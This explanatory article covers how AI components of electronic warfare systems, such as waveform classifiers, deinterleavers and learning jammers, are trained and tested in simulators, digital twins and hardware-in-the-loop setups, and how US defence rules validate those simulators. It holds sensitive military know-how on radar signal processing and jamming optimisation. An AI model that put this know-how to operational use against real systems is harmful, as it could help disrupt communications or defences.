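# High-Fidelity Simulation as the Basis for Trusting AI Decisions in Electronic Warfare

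## What does AI decide in electronic warfare, and why is it tested in simulation?

Electronic warfare (EW) is the military use of the electromagnetic spectrum to sense, disrupt or deceive an opponent and to protect one's own systems. Radars, radios, satellite links and jammers share that spectrum, so armed forces work hard to determine who is transmitting, what the transmission is for and whether to interfere with it. Machine learning now does part of this work, and developers train and test much of the software in simulators.

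An air-defence radar finds aircraft by sending out short pulses and detecting their echoes. When an aircraft flies within range, its receiver picks up those pulses along with other signals. It measures each pulse and stores the result as a pulse descriptor word (PDW), a short record of properties such as frequency, width and arrival time. It then sorts the records into groups that seem to come from the same transmitter and compares each group with a threat library, a stored table of known emitters and their signal parameters. A match puts a warning on the pilot's display and identifies a response that engineers prepared in advance, often a particular jamming signal.

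According to DARPA, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, conventional airborne electronic warfare systems must identify a radar before they can select a preprogrammed countermeasure.

### From the threat library to learned components

The military surveys the radars and radios it expects to meet, then programs its equipment to find and block them. Paul Tilghman, a DARPA programme manager, compared this method to a playbook in an interview for AFCEA's *Smarter AI for Electronic Warfare*. The method made sense while analog hardware fixed what a radar could transmit. A radar with a digital core can change its waveform in software, so an aircrew may meet a signal that nobody has surveyed. *AI and Machine Learning Enable Tactical Cognitive EW for the Soldier* (2016), from the US defence information centre DSIAC, reports that responding to a new signal used to take months. *DARPA extends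 cognitive electronic warfare development contract* (2016), an announcement by the contractor, BAE Systems, also attributes slow adaptation to reliance on a database. Both statements about conventional systems come from accounts of the technology that would replace them, so they are better evidence that the problem exists than of how large it is.

In the broad sense, cognitive EW uses software that infers what unfamiliar signals are, or chooses a response, instead of only looking both up in a table. Some specialists use a stricter definition. In *Cognitive RF Systems*, Karen Haigh (2026) defines a cognitive radio-frequency system as one that understands and predicts its signal environment, makes goal-directed decisions and learns from its own actions, all at the pace of the mission and with little human supervision. A receiver whose neural network never changes after delivery does not meet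 her definition, though manufacturers may well sell it as cognitive. Haigh treats cognition as a spectrum that starts at table lookup, and she advises developers to move along it in small steps.

*Using Digital Twins to Tame the Testing of AI/ML Systems* (Zurn and Arndt, 2023) describes a notional receiver design and identifies four places where learning or inference could supplement the older processing.

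Waveform recognition comes early in the chain. A conventional receiver measures how a pulse's frequency and phase vary, then identifies the waveform type using a table or a simple rule. This method fails if the radar's operators alter those properties beyond the table's limits. Its replacement is a deep neural network, a layered mathematical function with many adjustable weights. The network classifies waveforms much as an image classifier classifies pictures. Its input can be I/Q data, digitised samples that preserve a radio signal's amplitude and phase. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the network's classification errors on labelled examples. Designers hope the network will then classify waveforms correctly even when their parameters lie outside any preset limits.

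The next step is deinterleaving, in which the receiver sorts the mixed pulses from many radars into separate trains. Zurn and Arndt propose adding radio-frequency fingerprinting, which distinguishes transmitters by small features unique to each. For tracking and identification, they propose a tracker that maintains several hypotheses and weighs them by Bayesian inference, and a classifier that assigns an emitter to a general class when no library entry matches exactly.

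Receiver control is the fourth, less obvious place where AI makes decisions. This kind of receiver listens to only some frequencies at a time, following a schedule of looks, and in the cognitive version an inference engine optimises that schedule for a dense environment. If the schedule neglects a band, the receiver collects no pulses from a radar transmitting there, and no later component can make up for the loss. Errors also pass from one component to the next. If the sorter puts a pulse in the wrong train, the identifier receives false evidence. High scores for individual components are therefore a weaker guide to the whole receiver's performance than one might expect, and Zurn and Arndt would test every component again inside the complete system.

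### Perceiving, choosing and acting

These four tasks are perception, even if the look schedule involves a choice about where to listen. Choosing a response means deciding what to transmit, at what power and for how long. Amuru, Tekin and colleagues (2014), in *Jamming Bandits*, give an early and unusually explicit example. Their subject is a jammer that attacks a radio link without advance information about the link's transmission strategy. They treat the task as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who must discover by trial which slot machine pays best. At each step the algorithm picks a type of jamming signal, an average power level and the fraction of time to spend transmitting. It then monitors the acknowledgements that the two radios exchange, and from the share of failed packets it computes a score:

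C = max(PER − PER_target, 0) / JNR

PER is the packet error rate that the jammer causes, PER_target is the rate that PER has to exceed, and JNR is the jamming power relative to background noise. A high score means that the jammer causes a lot of disruption with little power.

Amuru and colleagues measure learning by regret, the total reward the best strategy would have earned with full knowledge of the link, minus the total the algorithm earned. They prove that regret grows more slowly than time, so the average shortfall per step shrinks towards zero. This is strong assurance, but the basic proof covers only a link that keeps one modulation scheme and one signal-to-noise ratio. A separate analysis covers links that adapt. They studied AI-driven jamming of communications mathematically and numerically, and report no trials of military equipment.

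Testing response also requires more modelling than testing perception. Every test needs an oracle, the rule or source of truth used to decide whether the behaviour was correct. For a waveform recogniser, simulation provides the oracle with little extra work, because the tester generated the signal and already has its label. For a jammer, the right answer depends on how the jamming affects the target radar, so the tester must also model that radar's processing and reactions. Zurn and Arndt similarly describe their receiver as essentially an open-loop system, one whose output does not alter its input, and warn that jammers will be harder.

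AI systems in electronic warfare also differ in who acts on their output. In decision support, software sorts or recommends and a person decides. The U.S. Army's *Artificial Intelligence improves Soldiers' electronic warfare user interface* describes an example in which AI relieves operators who face a crowded display of sensor data. In autonomous action, the equipment carries out the choice itself. Both arrangements can be used for recognition and for jamming. For example, a learned recogniser may feed a fully automatic jammer, and a learned jamming planner may only make suggestions.

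Tilghman argued that EW suits full autonomy, "within the right constrained profile", because the software controls no lethal weapon and a bad decision can be corrected almost at once. This argument works for a jamming signal that achieves nothing, since the system can try another, but it works less well for a missile radar that the system misses or misreads. Haigh warns that a rare radar mode may prove lethal before a system has observed it more than once. She also says that many in-mission decisions are made in seconds or less, which leaves a person little time to review them.

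### Learning systems since 2010

Military & Aerospace Electronics' *AI and machine learning take center stage in electronic warfare* dates one of the foundational projects, Behavioral Learning for Adaptive Electronic Warfare (BLADE), to 2010. BLADE dealt with radio communications, for which specialists had previously worked out countermeasures by hand in a laboratory. According to DARPA's *BLADE*, the project aimed to build equipment that detects a new radio threat in the field, devises a countermeasure and assesses from the threat's observable behaviour whether the countermeasure worked. DARPA now lists the programme as complete.

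Its sister programme, Adaptive Radar Countermeasures (ARC), applied the same idea to radar. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA issues solicitation for EW program to counter digitally programmable adaptive radar* (2012) reports that DARPA called for proposals in July of that year. DARPA wanted a system that could isolate an unknown radar signal among hostile, friendly and neutral ones, deduce the threat it poses, synthesise and transmit a countermeasure, and assess the effect. Assessing the effect is difficult because the aircraft cannot see the radar's display and must infer success from what the radar transmits next.

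ARC's testing used simulated inputs from early on. ASDNews' *Exelis, Leidos Continue Work to Counter Future Radar Threats* (2015) reports a subcontract worth up to $15.6 million for Exelis to demonstrate algorithms from Leidos in a hardware-in-the-loop environment, where real equipment receives simulated inputs in real time. BAE Systems, working on ARC in parallel, received a $13.3 million extension in November 2016. Its programme manager said in Mönch's *DARPA's Adaptive Radar Countermeasures (ARC) project* that the company would go on to test against the most advanced radars in the US inventory. DARPA later addressed the recognition problem with a programme on machine learning for radio signals. Defense Daily's *DARPA Taps BAE Systems To Develop AI* reports that BAE Systems won a three-year, $9.2 million contract under that programme.

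Little is publicly known about how well any of this worked. DARPA's summaries of ARC and BLADE state goals but no results. Tilghman said that testing had moved outside the laboratory and predicted availability in five to ten years, but he could not discuss test techniques. Shephard Media's *Fast decisions from cognitive electronic warfare technology may be crucial* put airborne jammers of this type at least ten years away.

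### The test venues

Developers usually begin with a software model of both the EW system and its surroundings. Some build a digital twin, a model of a particular system that they keep accurate by comparing it with data from the real one. Hardware-in-the-loop testing then adds the real receiver. AFCEA describes one US Air Force laboratory for this, AFEWES, a secure 42,000-square-foot building whose signal generators can test radar warning receivers, the conventional equipment in the aircraft example above. Tests can also take place in an anechoic chamber, a shielded room lined with material that absorbs radio waves and sometimes large enough for a whole aircraft. On an open-air range, real aircraft, ships or vehicles operate against real or surrogate emitters.

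| Venue | Realism | Speed | Repeatability | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software model | Good for digital components, weaker for antennas and analog circuits | Potentially faster than real time, with many copies in parallel | Exact, if the inputs and random settings stay the same | No radio emissions |
| Hardware in the loop | Real circuits, artificial signals | Real time only | High | Signals can stay inside cables and a secure building |
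| Anechoic chamber | Installed antennas and real radiation, but no terrain, weather or long distances | Real time, plus set-up | High | Shielding contains the emissions |
| Open-air range | Real movement and propagation, but a limited set of emitters | Real time, at the pace of flights | Low, since conditions change between runs | Outsiders may intercept the emissions |

For a conventional receiver, testers could treat the software model as a preliminary step and rely mostly on later test venues. Learned components make the software model more important because they need so many test cases. Haigh counts more than 1,000 controllable parameters in a single transceiver. If each had only two settings, there would be about 10^301 combinations, even before varying the incoming signals. No venue can test them all, but a fast one can sample far more of them. Speed also matters for training. Zurn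 and Arndt expect developers to retrain and retest a system throughout its service life as threats change, and very large training sets are slow to use on hardware that runs only in real time.

They therefore propose a hybrid that uses software for the digital parts, real hardware for the analog parts that are hard to model, and data from the open-air range to check both. This engineering proposal for cognitive EW has no measured results. Zurn and Arndt report that some EW testers would rather spend the money on better operational testing, and they concede that enthusiasts have oversold digital simulation in the past. Official practice also lagged behind the idea. They cite a 2022 memo from the Pentagon's Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), whose office reports independently on weapon tests. About 7% of all programmes under its oversight, not only those in EW, had built or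 planned a digital twin, and none had used one for operational testing.

### Fidelity, predictability and trust

Fidelity is how closely a simulation matches the real thing in a stated respect. A simulator can have high fidelity in one respect and low fidelity in another, though people often call one "high-fidelity" without saying in what respect. A stream of PDWs may reproduce a radar's pulse timing perfectly and still be useless for testing a recogniser that works on I/Q data, because it contains no samples of the waveform. Simulated samples may also lack the noise, harmonics and distortion that real receiver circuits add, and Zurn and Arndt caution that a model without these effects may not predict real performance. A simulation needs high fidelity in whatever features the software uses, and the designers of a neural network may not be sure which those are.

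Predictability is how well testers can say in advance what a system will do in given conditions, including conditions they did not test. A predictable system can still be wrong. For example, a library receiver will probably fail when it meets a radar that is not in its table, but an engineer with a copy of the table can predict that failure. Zurn and Arndt give five reasons why autonomous AI systems are harder to predict: the number of possible states grows explosively, small changes in input can produce large changes in output, the internal workings are opaque, behaviour changes over time, and components in combination may do things that none does alone.

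A system is trustworthy if it performs its task dependably in the conditions for which people intend to use it. Trust is the willingness of aircrews, commanders and officials to rely on it. Each can exist without the other. Tilghman thought the remaining hurdles might be more cultural than technological, and in JED's *FTCN Replay* Haigh warns that institutional barriers are slowing adoption. Both are talking about trust. They may be right that the military is too reluctant, but neither reluctance nor an impressive demonstration changes how well a classifier works. A test can provide evidence of trustworthiness, which people may then weigh well or badly.

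Advocates of simulation-based testing rest their case on the claim that success in a sufficiently realistic simulator justifies relying on the system's decisions in the field. This requires the simulator to match reality in the features that drive those decisions. The tested cases must also be a fair guide to the untested ones, including those an opponent creates on purpose. Finally, the system in the field must be the one that passed the test, which is difficult to ensure for any system that meets Haigh's definition. She describes designs in which engineers train a deep network before the mission, freeze most of it and let a small final part retrain in flight. A test of the finished model covers only the version that existed that day, so Haigh wants testers to validate the learning process by checking how much data it needs, how fast it adapts, and whether the system can judge its own confidence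 when a signal is new.

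## How does a simulator reproduce the signals an electronic warfare system receives?

The simulator must calculate the signal that would reach a receiver at a particular place and moment, then deliver it in a form the receiver or its software can accept. For illustration, suppose a radar transmits a pulse at 10 GHz, and an aircraft 30 km away is flying straight towards it at 300 metres a second. The steps below follow the order of those in the notional cognitive EW receiver that Zurn and Arndt describe.

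### One pulse, from script to classifier

The pulse starts with a script in which a test designer lists the radars and their positions, the background transmitters, the aircraft's flight path, and what the pilot and the other avionics do. A scenario generator executes this script and sends synchronised messages to the other models, so that the radar transmits when the aircraft is at the right point. The scripts largely determine which situations a test covers. Zurn and Arndt recommend building a separate tool to measure that coverage, since the designer cannot easily judge it by reading the scripts.

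The emitter model turns each message into a pulse descriptor word (PDW) that specifies the pulse. In this design, a second model, based on machine learning, produces waveforms outside the parameters of known radars to train components that have to generalise. A digital generator then converts the PDWs into a stream of I/Q samples. Software tags the data with its emitter, frequency band and environmental effects, and these tags later provide the test oracle.

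Next comes propagation. DeLude, Driscoll and colleagues (2024), in *Real-time Digital RF Emulation*, set out the physics for a DARPA-funded emulator of radars and other radio equipment. Leaving reflections aside, the signal that reaches the aircraft is:

r(t) = G · C(d) · e^(−j2πfvt/c) · s(t − d/c)

Here s(t) is the transmitted signal, G is the antenna's gain in the direction of the aircraft, C(d) is the loss over the distance d, f is the carrier frequency, v is the speed at which the two objects move apart, and c is the speed of light. The last factor delays the pulse by 100 microseconds. A simulator running at 1.25 billion samples a second can produce this delay by holding each sample in memory for 125,000 sampling intervals. The exponential factor is the Doppler shift. Because the aircraft is approaching, v is negative and the frequency rises by 10 kHz. The loss follows an inverse square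 law, so the aircraft receives four times as much power at half the distance.

The pulse also reaches the aircraft after bouncing off hills, buildings or other aircraft, an effect called multipath. Each path has its own delay, loss and Doppler shift, and the copies can reinforce or cancel one another at the antenna. DeLude and colleagues represent a reflecting object as a set of points that absorb the incoming signal and re-emit it.

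They call modelling every physical phenomenon hugely impractical, and they explain what they leave out. For example, they assume that an antenna's gain is constant across the signal's bandwidth. They also represent motion as a frequency shift, although real motion slightly compresses or stretches the whole signal. At 300 metres a second, this changes the signal's length by about one part in a million. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Multisystem Simulation with T2OURNAMINT* (2017), which describes a simulator for conventional radars and jammers, also treats a single frequency offset as sufficient for most radar waveforms.

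These approximations are probably harmless for a receiver that measures only a pulse's frequency and width, but their effect on a neural network is harder to judge. The clearest case is radio-frequency fingerprinting, because a network can't learn to tell emitters apart by their imperfections if the simulated pulses have none.

The model of the aircraft's antenna can be a fairly simple table of gains for each frequency, polarisation and direction. The analogue front end is harder to model. It is a chain of limiters, amplifiers, filters, mixers and converters, some of which respond non-linearly, so a strong pulse can produce harmonics at frequencies the radar did not transmit. The digital stages that follow are easier to copy, because engineers can run the receiver's own firmware and flight software in a virtual environment if they reproduce the timing between the receiver's different clocks.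 This code detects the pulse, measures it and writes a new pulse descriptor word (PDW).

Finally, the waveform classifier processes the I/Q samples and outputs a label, such as "linear chirp" for a pulse whose frequency sweeps steadily up or down. The tester compares this label with the tag the simulator attached at the start.

### What a pulse descriptor word leaves out

In this chain, the emitter model produces one PDW as an instruction, and the receiver produces another as a measurement, which may contain errors. Some simulators skip the steps between the two and supply PDWs directly to the sorting software.

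Rohde & Schwarz's *Interface Control Document R&S®SMW-K503/-K504* (2025), a specification for one of the company's signal generators, shows how little a PDW contains. The basic version is 256 bits long and gives the start time, offsets for frequency, power and phase, and a description of the pulse. The generator can build a rectangular pulse, a chirp or a Barker code, which is a short fixed pattern of phase reversals. For any other shape, the PDW contains only the index number of a waveform the user has stored in advance.

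A PDW therefore contains enough information to generate a standard pulse, but not to reproduce the signal that arrives at an antenna. It has no field for a transmitter's fingerprint, receiver noise or the distortion that multipath causes within a pulse. When two pulses overlap, a real receiver may merge them into one false measurement, but a simulated list will contain two clean records unless the programmer adds an error model.

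Converting the PDWs into real radio signals restores part of what is missing. *Generation of Radar Signals in a Hardware in the Loop (HIL) Environment* (Kehl-Waas, 2021) explains how the Rohde & Schwarz generator does this for conventional EW equipment. The generator accepts up to six parallel streams, each with up to two million pulses a second, and can combine them into overlapping signals.

In Mobility Engineering Tech, Jeremy Twaits of the instrument maker NI calls PDWs a lossy format that may not capture every waveform a cognitive radar could transmit. He argues for using I/Q data throughout, especially if developers trained the system under test on complete signals. NI sells equipment that generates I/Q data, so he has a commercial interest in this conclusion. The Rohde & Schwarz specification still supports his basic point, although stored waveforms are a partial workaround.

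Simulated PDWs are adequate for some questions, such as how well a new deinterleaving method sorts pulses, because deinterleavers in conventional receivers also work from PDWs. They also let researchers test these methods without access to classified recordings. *Physics-guided deep metric learning with continuous time embeddings for open-world radar pulse* (2026) evaluates a neural network for deinterleaving on the Turing Synthetic Radar Dataset, which the Alan Turing Institute released for this purpose. The dataset's test files contain up to 110 transmitters, with fixed, staggered or jittered intervals between pulses. The network's input is less crowded than that total suggests, because each test window covers 256 pulses and includes only about nine active transmitters on average.

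The simulator may also omit information that a real receiver would have. *Deinterleaving RADAR emitters with optimal transport distances* (2023) simulates measurement errors, outliers and missing pulses, but its simulated receiver is stationary and omnidirectional. The paper's sorting methods therefore cannot use a pulse's direction of arrival, one of the most useful clues for separating similar radars in different places.

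### Data rates and the speed of simulation

Suppose a simulator produces 1.25 billion complex samples a second. Each sample takes up four bytes, two for the in-phase part and two for the quadrature part, which together encode amplitude and phase, so the simulator outputs 5 gigabytes a second. If it instead describes the same environment with PDWs, at one million pulses a second and 32 bytes per pulse, it outputs 32 megabytes a second, about 1/156 as much. An hour of I/Q data takes up 18 terabytes, while an hour of PDWs takes up about 115 gigabytes.

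The ratio depends on how many pulses occur each second, because I/Q sampling continues between pulses while PDWs take up space only when a pulse occurs. With 1,000 pulses a second, the PDW stream would shrink to 32 kilobytes a second, but the I/Q stream would still be 5 gigabytes a second. Each of the generator's network connections carries one gigabit a second, so the PDW stream in the main example fits easily through one connection, while the I/Q stream would need 40.

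These rates apply to a simulation running in real time. To run ten times faster, a computer must handle 50 gigabytes of I/Q data a second, or 320 megabytes of PDWs. The simulator must also apply the propagation effects to every sample. In *Real-time Digital RF Emulation*, the companion paper to DeLude's, Mukherjee, Mao and colleagues (2024) report that software simulation of the physics runs orders of magnitude slower than real time.

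In the traditional method, each of M objects may reflect a signal from any object towards any other, so the work per sample grows with M³. For 200 objects and a bandwidth of 2 GHz, Mukherjee and colleagues estimate that this requires 16 quadrillion multiply-and-add operations a second. DeLude and colleagues reduce the growth to M² by combining each object's incoming signals before sending them out again. They calculate that this cuts the work for 200 objects by a factor of about 100.

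The saving requires assuming that a reflection's strength is the product of two factors, one for the incoming angle and one for the outgoing angle. DeLude and colleagues consider this assumption mild. But a single reflecting point of this kind cannot reproduce a mirror-like surface, which reflects signals from each incoming direction in a different outgoing direction. Models with many points can come closer, but they require more computation.

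Zurn and Arndt can expect training to run faster than real time because their design separates generating the data from using it. Engineers can calculate the signals once, however long that takes, then store them and replay them many times into the AI component alone. Replay requires no propagation calculations, and several copies of the component can train in parallel. The speed advantage is therefore plausible for training on stored data, but much less so for a fresh I/Q simulation with many interacting objects.

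### The hybrid digital twin

In Zurn and Arndt's hybrid, one simulated environment supplies signals to both the hardware and software versions of the receiver. The signals come from recordings of real transmissions, a laboratory generator that produces actual radio signals, or the digital chain described above. Recordings have the highest fidelity, but they often lack labels, and analysts cannot always work out which transmitter produced which part. Digital signals are perfectly labeled, but it is uncertain how realistic they are.

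The twin also lets engineers isolate each AI component. They run the complete data set through the receiver once and record everything that arrives at the component's input. They then inject this recording directly into the component and pair each input with the output it should produce. This lets them control the inputs closely and see the results immediately. The components earlier in the chain must already be trained, because their outputs form part of the recording. This is manageable in a receiver, where data flow mostly in one direction, but Zurn and Arndt expect difficulty in systems with feedback, where engineers may have to train several components in repeated rounds.

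Training and testing then alternate between software and hardware:

1. Engineers train and test the isolated component in the software twin, if possible faster than real time.
2. They repeat the test in the real receiver and may fine-tune the component there.
3. They return the component to the complete software receiver and look for problems that arise from its interaction with other parts. If the training data caused the problem, they adjust the data and go back to the first step.
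4. They test the complete hardware receiver. If it performs acceptably, they start on the next component.

At the end they test the whole system again in both versions, to check that later changes have not damaged earlier functions.

The analogue front end is the weak point of the simulation. Zurn and Arndt concede that it may not be feasible to build a high-fidelity model of it, or to feed digitised signals into such a model. Their software twin therefore sends the I/Q data straight to the digital stages. This makes the twin much easier to build, but the AI components train on data that lacks the effects of the real circuits.

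They suggest adding the missing front-end effects artificially in a "style transfer" block, which they expect to bring its own challenges. Engineers can only add effects they have already characterised, so they would still need to understand the front end. The hardware stage includes the real circuits but is slow, so most of the training would take place without the front end and only the final adjustments with it.

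The paper reports no measured results for this notional receiver, so it doesn't show how large the penalty would be. Zurn and Arndt also expect the hybrid to take significant effort to build and maintain.

### Open and closed loops

Kehl-Waas uses a radar warning receiver to illustrate open-loop testing. The simulator plays a scenario, and the tester watches the display to see whether the receiver identifies every threat. In closed-loop testing, the simulator uses the equipment's output to update its virtual world and calculate the next input, all in real time.

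Simulating a jammer requires a closed loop, in which the radar reacts to the jamming. Suppose the aircraft in the example begins to transmit noise at 10 GHz. The radar may change frequency, alter its waveform or leave the target to another radar. The next pulse depends on this choice, so the simulator must model the radar's receiver, signal processing and decision rules, which an opponent keeps secret. Recordings cannot replace this information because they contain only the radar's behaviour on the day they were made. Twaits notes the same limitation in the car industry, where recorded drives are extremely realistic but cannot respond when the car is steered differently.

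Even the cognitive receiver is not completely open-loop, because its look schedule affects which pulses it collects. The radars do not react to it, so engineers can reuse one simulated environment for many tests. But if they retrain the scheduler, they will probably have to remake the recordings they inject into isolated components, because the receiver will collect different pulses.

Closed loops also require strict timing. A radar calculates distance from the time an echo takes to return, so one extra microsecond of processing delay makes a target appear 150 metres too far away. The emulator in Mukherjee and colleagues' paper subtracts its known processing time from the delay it has to simulate. This works only if the processing takes less time than the real signal would take to travel, which sets a minimum distance between simulated objects. Their test chip connected four objects at a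 bandwidth of 518 MHz and covered distances from 0.67 to 9.5 km. A version on reprogrammable hardware handled nine objects at 215 MHz. These are measured results for conventional signal emulation, and they are far below the 200 objects at 2 GHz in the paper's example.

By 2017 the US Navy was already using an earlier closed-loop simulator, T2OURNAMINT. MIT Lincoln Laboratory built it for the Navy to run in-service jammers against an emulated air-defence radar. It could connect up to four single-channel systems at frequencies between 2 and 18 GHz, and it simulated delays equivalent to thousands of kilometres with a resolution finer than a millimetre. The simulator calculated reflections from terrain in software and added them to the signals of the real equipment. The Laboratory describes the architecture in some detail but does not compare the simulator's results with those from a test range.

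DARPA's Digital RF Battlespace Emulator (DRBE) aims for the same kind of interaction on a much larger scale. DARPA's *DRBE* targets at least ten quadrillion operations a second and an end-to-end delay under ten microseconds. Radio signals travel about 300 metres in a microsecond, so a delay of five microseconds, for example, would rule out simulated paths shorter than 1.5 km. DARPA's *Off to the races* (2025) describes the finished system as the world's largest high-fidelity, real-time virtual radio range and recommends it for testing AI-enabled EW. DARPA planned to transfer the first system to a Navy laboratory in late 2025. According to Defense News' *Pentagon's realistic electronic warfare system to move to Navy lab* (2025), it occupies a few server racks and needs additional power and cooling. Neither account gives a measurement of its fidelity or a test result for an AI system.

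### Closed loops without the physics

To make a simulator respond to an AI's actions, academic researchers often leave out most of the physics. *RFRL Gym* (Rosen, Rochez and colleagues, 2024) presents an open simulation environment for reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and reward. The agent can practise avoiding other transmitters or jamming them. The paper's demonstrations divide the spectrum into 10 channels and time into 100 steps. A jamming agent scores +1 if it transmits in the same channel as its target, −1 if it transmits elsewhere, and 0 if it stays silent.

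The agent learned within five rounds of training to jam a target that stayed in one channel. It failed against a slightly more complicated target, which repeatedly spent two steps in channel 4 and one in channel 5. The agent could see only the target's current channel. When the target was in channel 5, the agent knew channel 4 came next, but when it was in channel 4, either channel was equally likely. The agent therefore transmitted only when certain and scored 33 out of a possible 100. In another scenario, it had to avoid a transmitter that moved to empty channels, and the agent's behaviour never settled.

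These experiments are useful for finding out what a learning algorithm can do with a given amount of information, but they are very weak evidence about a real jammer. In the simulator, jamming succeeds whenever two transmitters share a channel, regardless of power, distance or waveform. The simulator also awards the score directly, whereas a real jammer has to infer whether it succeeded. Some of the scripted opponents know exactly who is transmitting where, which no real radio does. RFRL Gym currently has reactive opponents but almost no propagation, although Rosen and colleagues plan to add fading, multipath and real radio hardware. Zurn and Arndt's twin would model propagation in detail, but its radars would not react.

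### Recent twins and testbeds

Civil researchers have gone further in building twins and publishing how they work. *Curated Wireless Datasets for Aerial Network Research* (2025) describes the twin of AERPAW, a testbed for radios carried by drones. The twin runs all the real testbed's software and simulates only the drones' airframes, the radios and the propagation between them, at the level of I/Q samples. Its servers can host several hundred copies at once. Mainly for safety, experimenters must develop their software in the twin before they can transfer it to the real drones.

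Colosseum, a large emulator for wireless networks, connects real radios through simulated channels. According to *Cross-Layer Optimization and System-Level Design of Next-Generation Wireless Networks via Intelligent RAN* (2026), its operators calculate the propagation scenarios in advance and replay them in real time. This avoids much of the computation that DRBE must do. The radios can still react to one another, but the channels change only as calculated beforehand. *ACHEM* (2026) reports that Colosseum supports up to 256 nodes, but warns that such hardware emulators are expensive and soon out of date. It favors an emulator built entirely in software as a compromise.

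*Physics Driven Digital Twin Model for Evaluation of GNSS User Receiver Equipment* (2026) describes a satellite-navigation model that may be the closest civilian counterpart to a digital twin of an EW receiver. The model simulates the GPS signal from end to end, including atmospheric delays, and can feed the result to a real receiver. The researchers tested stationary, moderate and fast motion and report close agreement between the simulated values and the receiver's measurements. They leave to future work the features an EW test would need most, which are advanced interference, deliberate deception and real-time closed-loop testing.

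A 2023 agreement between BAE Systems and the US Navy covers EW models for the Joint Simulation Environment (JSE), the US military's high-fidelity simulator for air combat. BAE Systems' *Shaping electromagnetic warfare in an integrated simulation environment* (2024) promises highly realistic models of dense threats but reports no results. BAE Systems also makes the F-35's EW equipment, which the JSE helps to test, so someone other than BAE Systems needs to check its models.

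## How is the simulator itself checked against reality?

Engineers check a simulator by comparing it with measurements of real equipment. An official then decides whether the match is close enough for a particular test. The US Department of Defense (DoD) calls this process verification, validation and accreditation (VV&A) and applies the same definitions to all its models and simulations, whether or not they involve EW or AI.

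### Verification, validation and accreditation

Instruction 5000.61 (DoD, 2024) defines verification as determining whether a model accurately represents its developer's description and specifications. Validation determines how accurately the model represents the real world for its intended use. Accreditation is the official certification that the model is acceptable for a specific purpose.

A simulator might include a module that calculates how a radar signal weakens with distance, using the inverse square law as its specification requires. A programmer can verify the module by confirming that doubling the distance cuts the received power to a quarter. To validate it, engineers have to measure a real radar at several distances. Over the sea, they might find that the real signal rises and falls as reflections from the water reinforce or cancel it, while the simulated signal fades smoothly.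 The module still passes verification because it meets its specification, but the specification left out the reflections.

Whether this error matters depends on the test. It would hardly affect a comparison of deinterleaving methods that sort pulses by their timing, but it could ruin an estimate of the distance at which a receiver first detects the radar. An official could reasonably accredit the module for the comparison and refuse it for the estimate, using the same validation results. Because accreditation is only meaningful for a particular use, DoD requires a detailed statement of the intended use, covering the problem, how the user will run the simulation and the kind of output.

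Different organisations make these judgements. Developers can do much of the verification themselves. For operational tests, in which military crews use a system in realistic conditions, the service's own test agency accredits the simulation. The Defense Intelligence Agency has final authority over whether a model of foreign forces is valid, so contractors such as BAE Systems, which builds threat models for the JSE, cannot give their own models final approval.

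### The rules for operational tests

Manual 5000.102, from DoD (2024), contains the detailed rules for simulation in operational tests. It took effect in December 2024 and replaced three DOT&E memos, the oldest from 2002. It covers digital twins, hardware in the loop and threat models whenever their results stand in for live data that a test requires. Its main requirements are:

- The test agency sets the acceptance criteria at the start, including how much uncertainty it will tolerate.
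- The validation plan lists the outputs that engineers will compare with live data, and the range of conditions for the comparison.
- Engineers may not validate a model with data they used to create, fit or train it.
- Planners must justify the number of live and simulated trials in advance, for example with a power analysis, which estimates the smallest sample that could reveal a difference of a given size.
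- Reports must estimate both random error, which shrinks as samples accumulate, and systematic error, which does not.
- For programmes under DOT&E oversight, the agency must accredit the simulation before the runs that count, unless DOT&E grants a waiver.

The timing in the first and last rules makes it harder for an agency to change its criteria after seeing the weapon's score. An old accreditation does not automatically cover a new use, because reviewers must check that the earlier validation still applies.

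The manual is more flexible about conditions that have no live data. Engineers may extend results using physical laws, compare the model with another high-fidelity model or ask experts to review it. They may also break the model into parts and validate each part and the connections between them. If the gap is too large, the agency may have to refuse accreditation for those conditions. DoD's *Modeling and Simulation for T&E Guidebook* (2025), which the developmental and operational test offices produced together, gives further guidance.

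These rules seem to remain in force after the overhaul of Pentagon testing in 2025 and 2026. DOT&E's *DoDI 5000.98 and DoDM Information* still presents the manual and its parent, Instruction 5000.98, in which DoD (2024) sets general policy for operational testing. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* records an April 2026 change to the general acquisition instruction but no successor to 5000.98.

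The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, made 13 recommendations on weapon testing, including policy changes to promote digital twins. GAO reports that DoD accepted seven, accepted five in part and rejected one, and that in March 2026 officials were still planning the policy revision that would give testers an earlier say in programmes and in access to digital twins.

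Enforcement has changed much more than the text. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that in May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30. Staffing had risen to 45 by September. The list of programmes under DOT&E oversight fell from 265 to 173 in a year, partly because some programmes had finished testing or ended. DOT&E's review of validation plans and the rule about accreditation before scored runs apply only to programmes on this list, so a shorter list means fewer outside checks on simulators.

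GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) concludes that the cuts reduced the office's capacity to oversee tests. Staff told the auditors that they now handled programmes outside their expertise and, according to Military Times, named EW as one of the gaps. The auditors identified a higher risk of undetected faults but no confirmed case. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Pentagon ended public access to its weapon-testing reports in August 2026, which will also make the testing harder for outsiders to judge. Those reports had been the main public source on the JSE.

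### Validation by replay

Zurn and Arndt also propose a way to validate the digital twin of their notional cognitive EW receiver, which should work equally well for a conventional one. Validation begins as soon as the real receiver exists, with data from an anechoic chamber, and continues on the open-air range:

1. An aircraft carrying the real receiver flies among ground and airborne threat simulators. A recorder captures the radio signals at the point where they enter the receiver. Other instruments log the aircraft's position, what each threat is doing and what other transmitters are active. Engineers also save data from inside the receiver, such as I/Q samples, PDWs and the list of emitters it is tracking.
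2. Back in the laboratory, engineers play the recorded signals into the twin.
3. They compare the final outputs. The twin should identify the same radars as the real receiver did, at about the same moments.
4. They compare the intermediate data, component by component.
5. They trace each difference to its cause, correct the twin and repeat the comparison.

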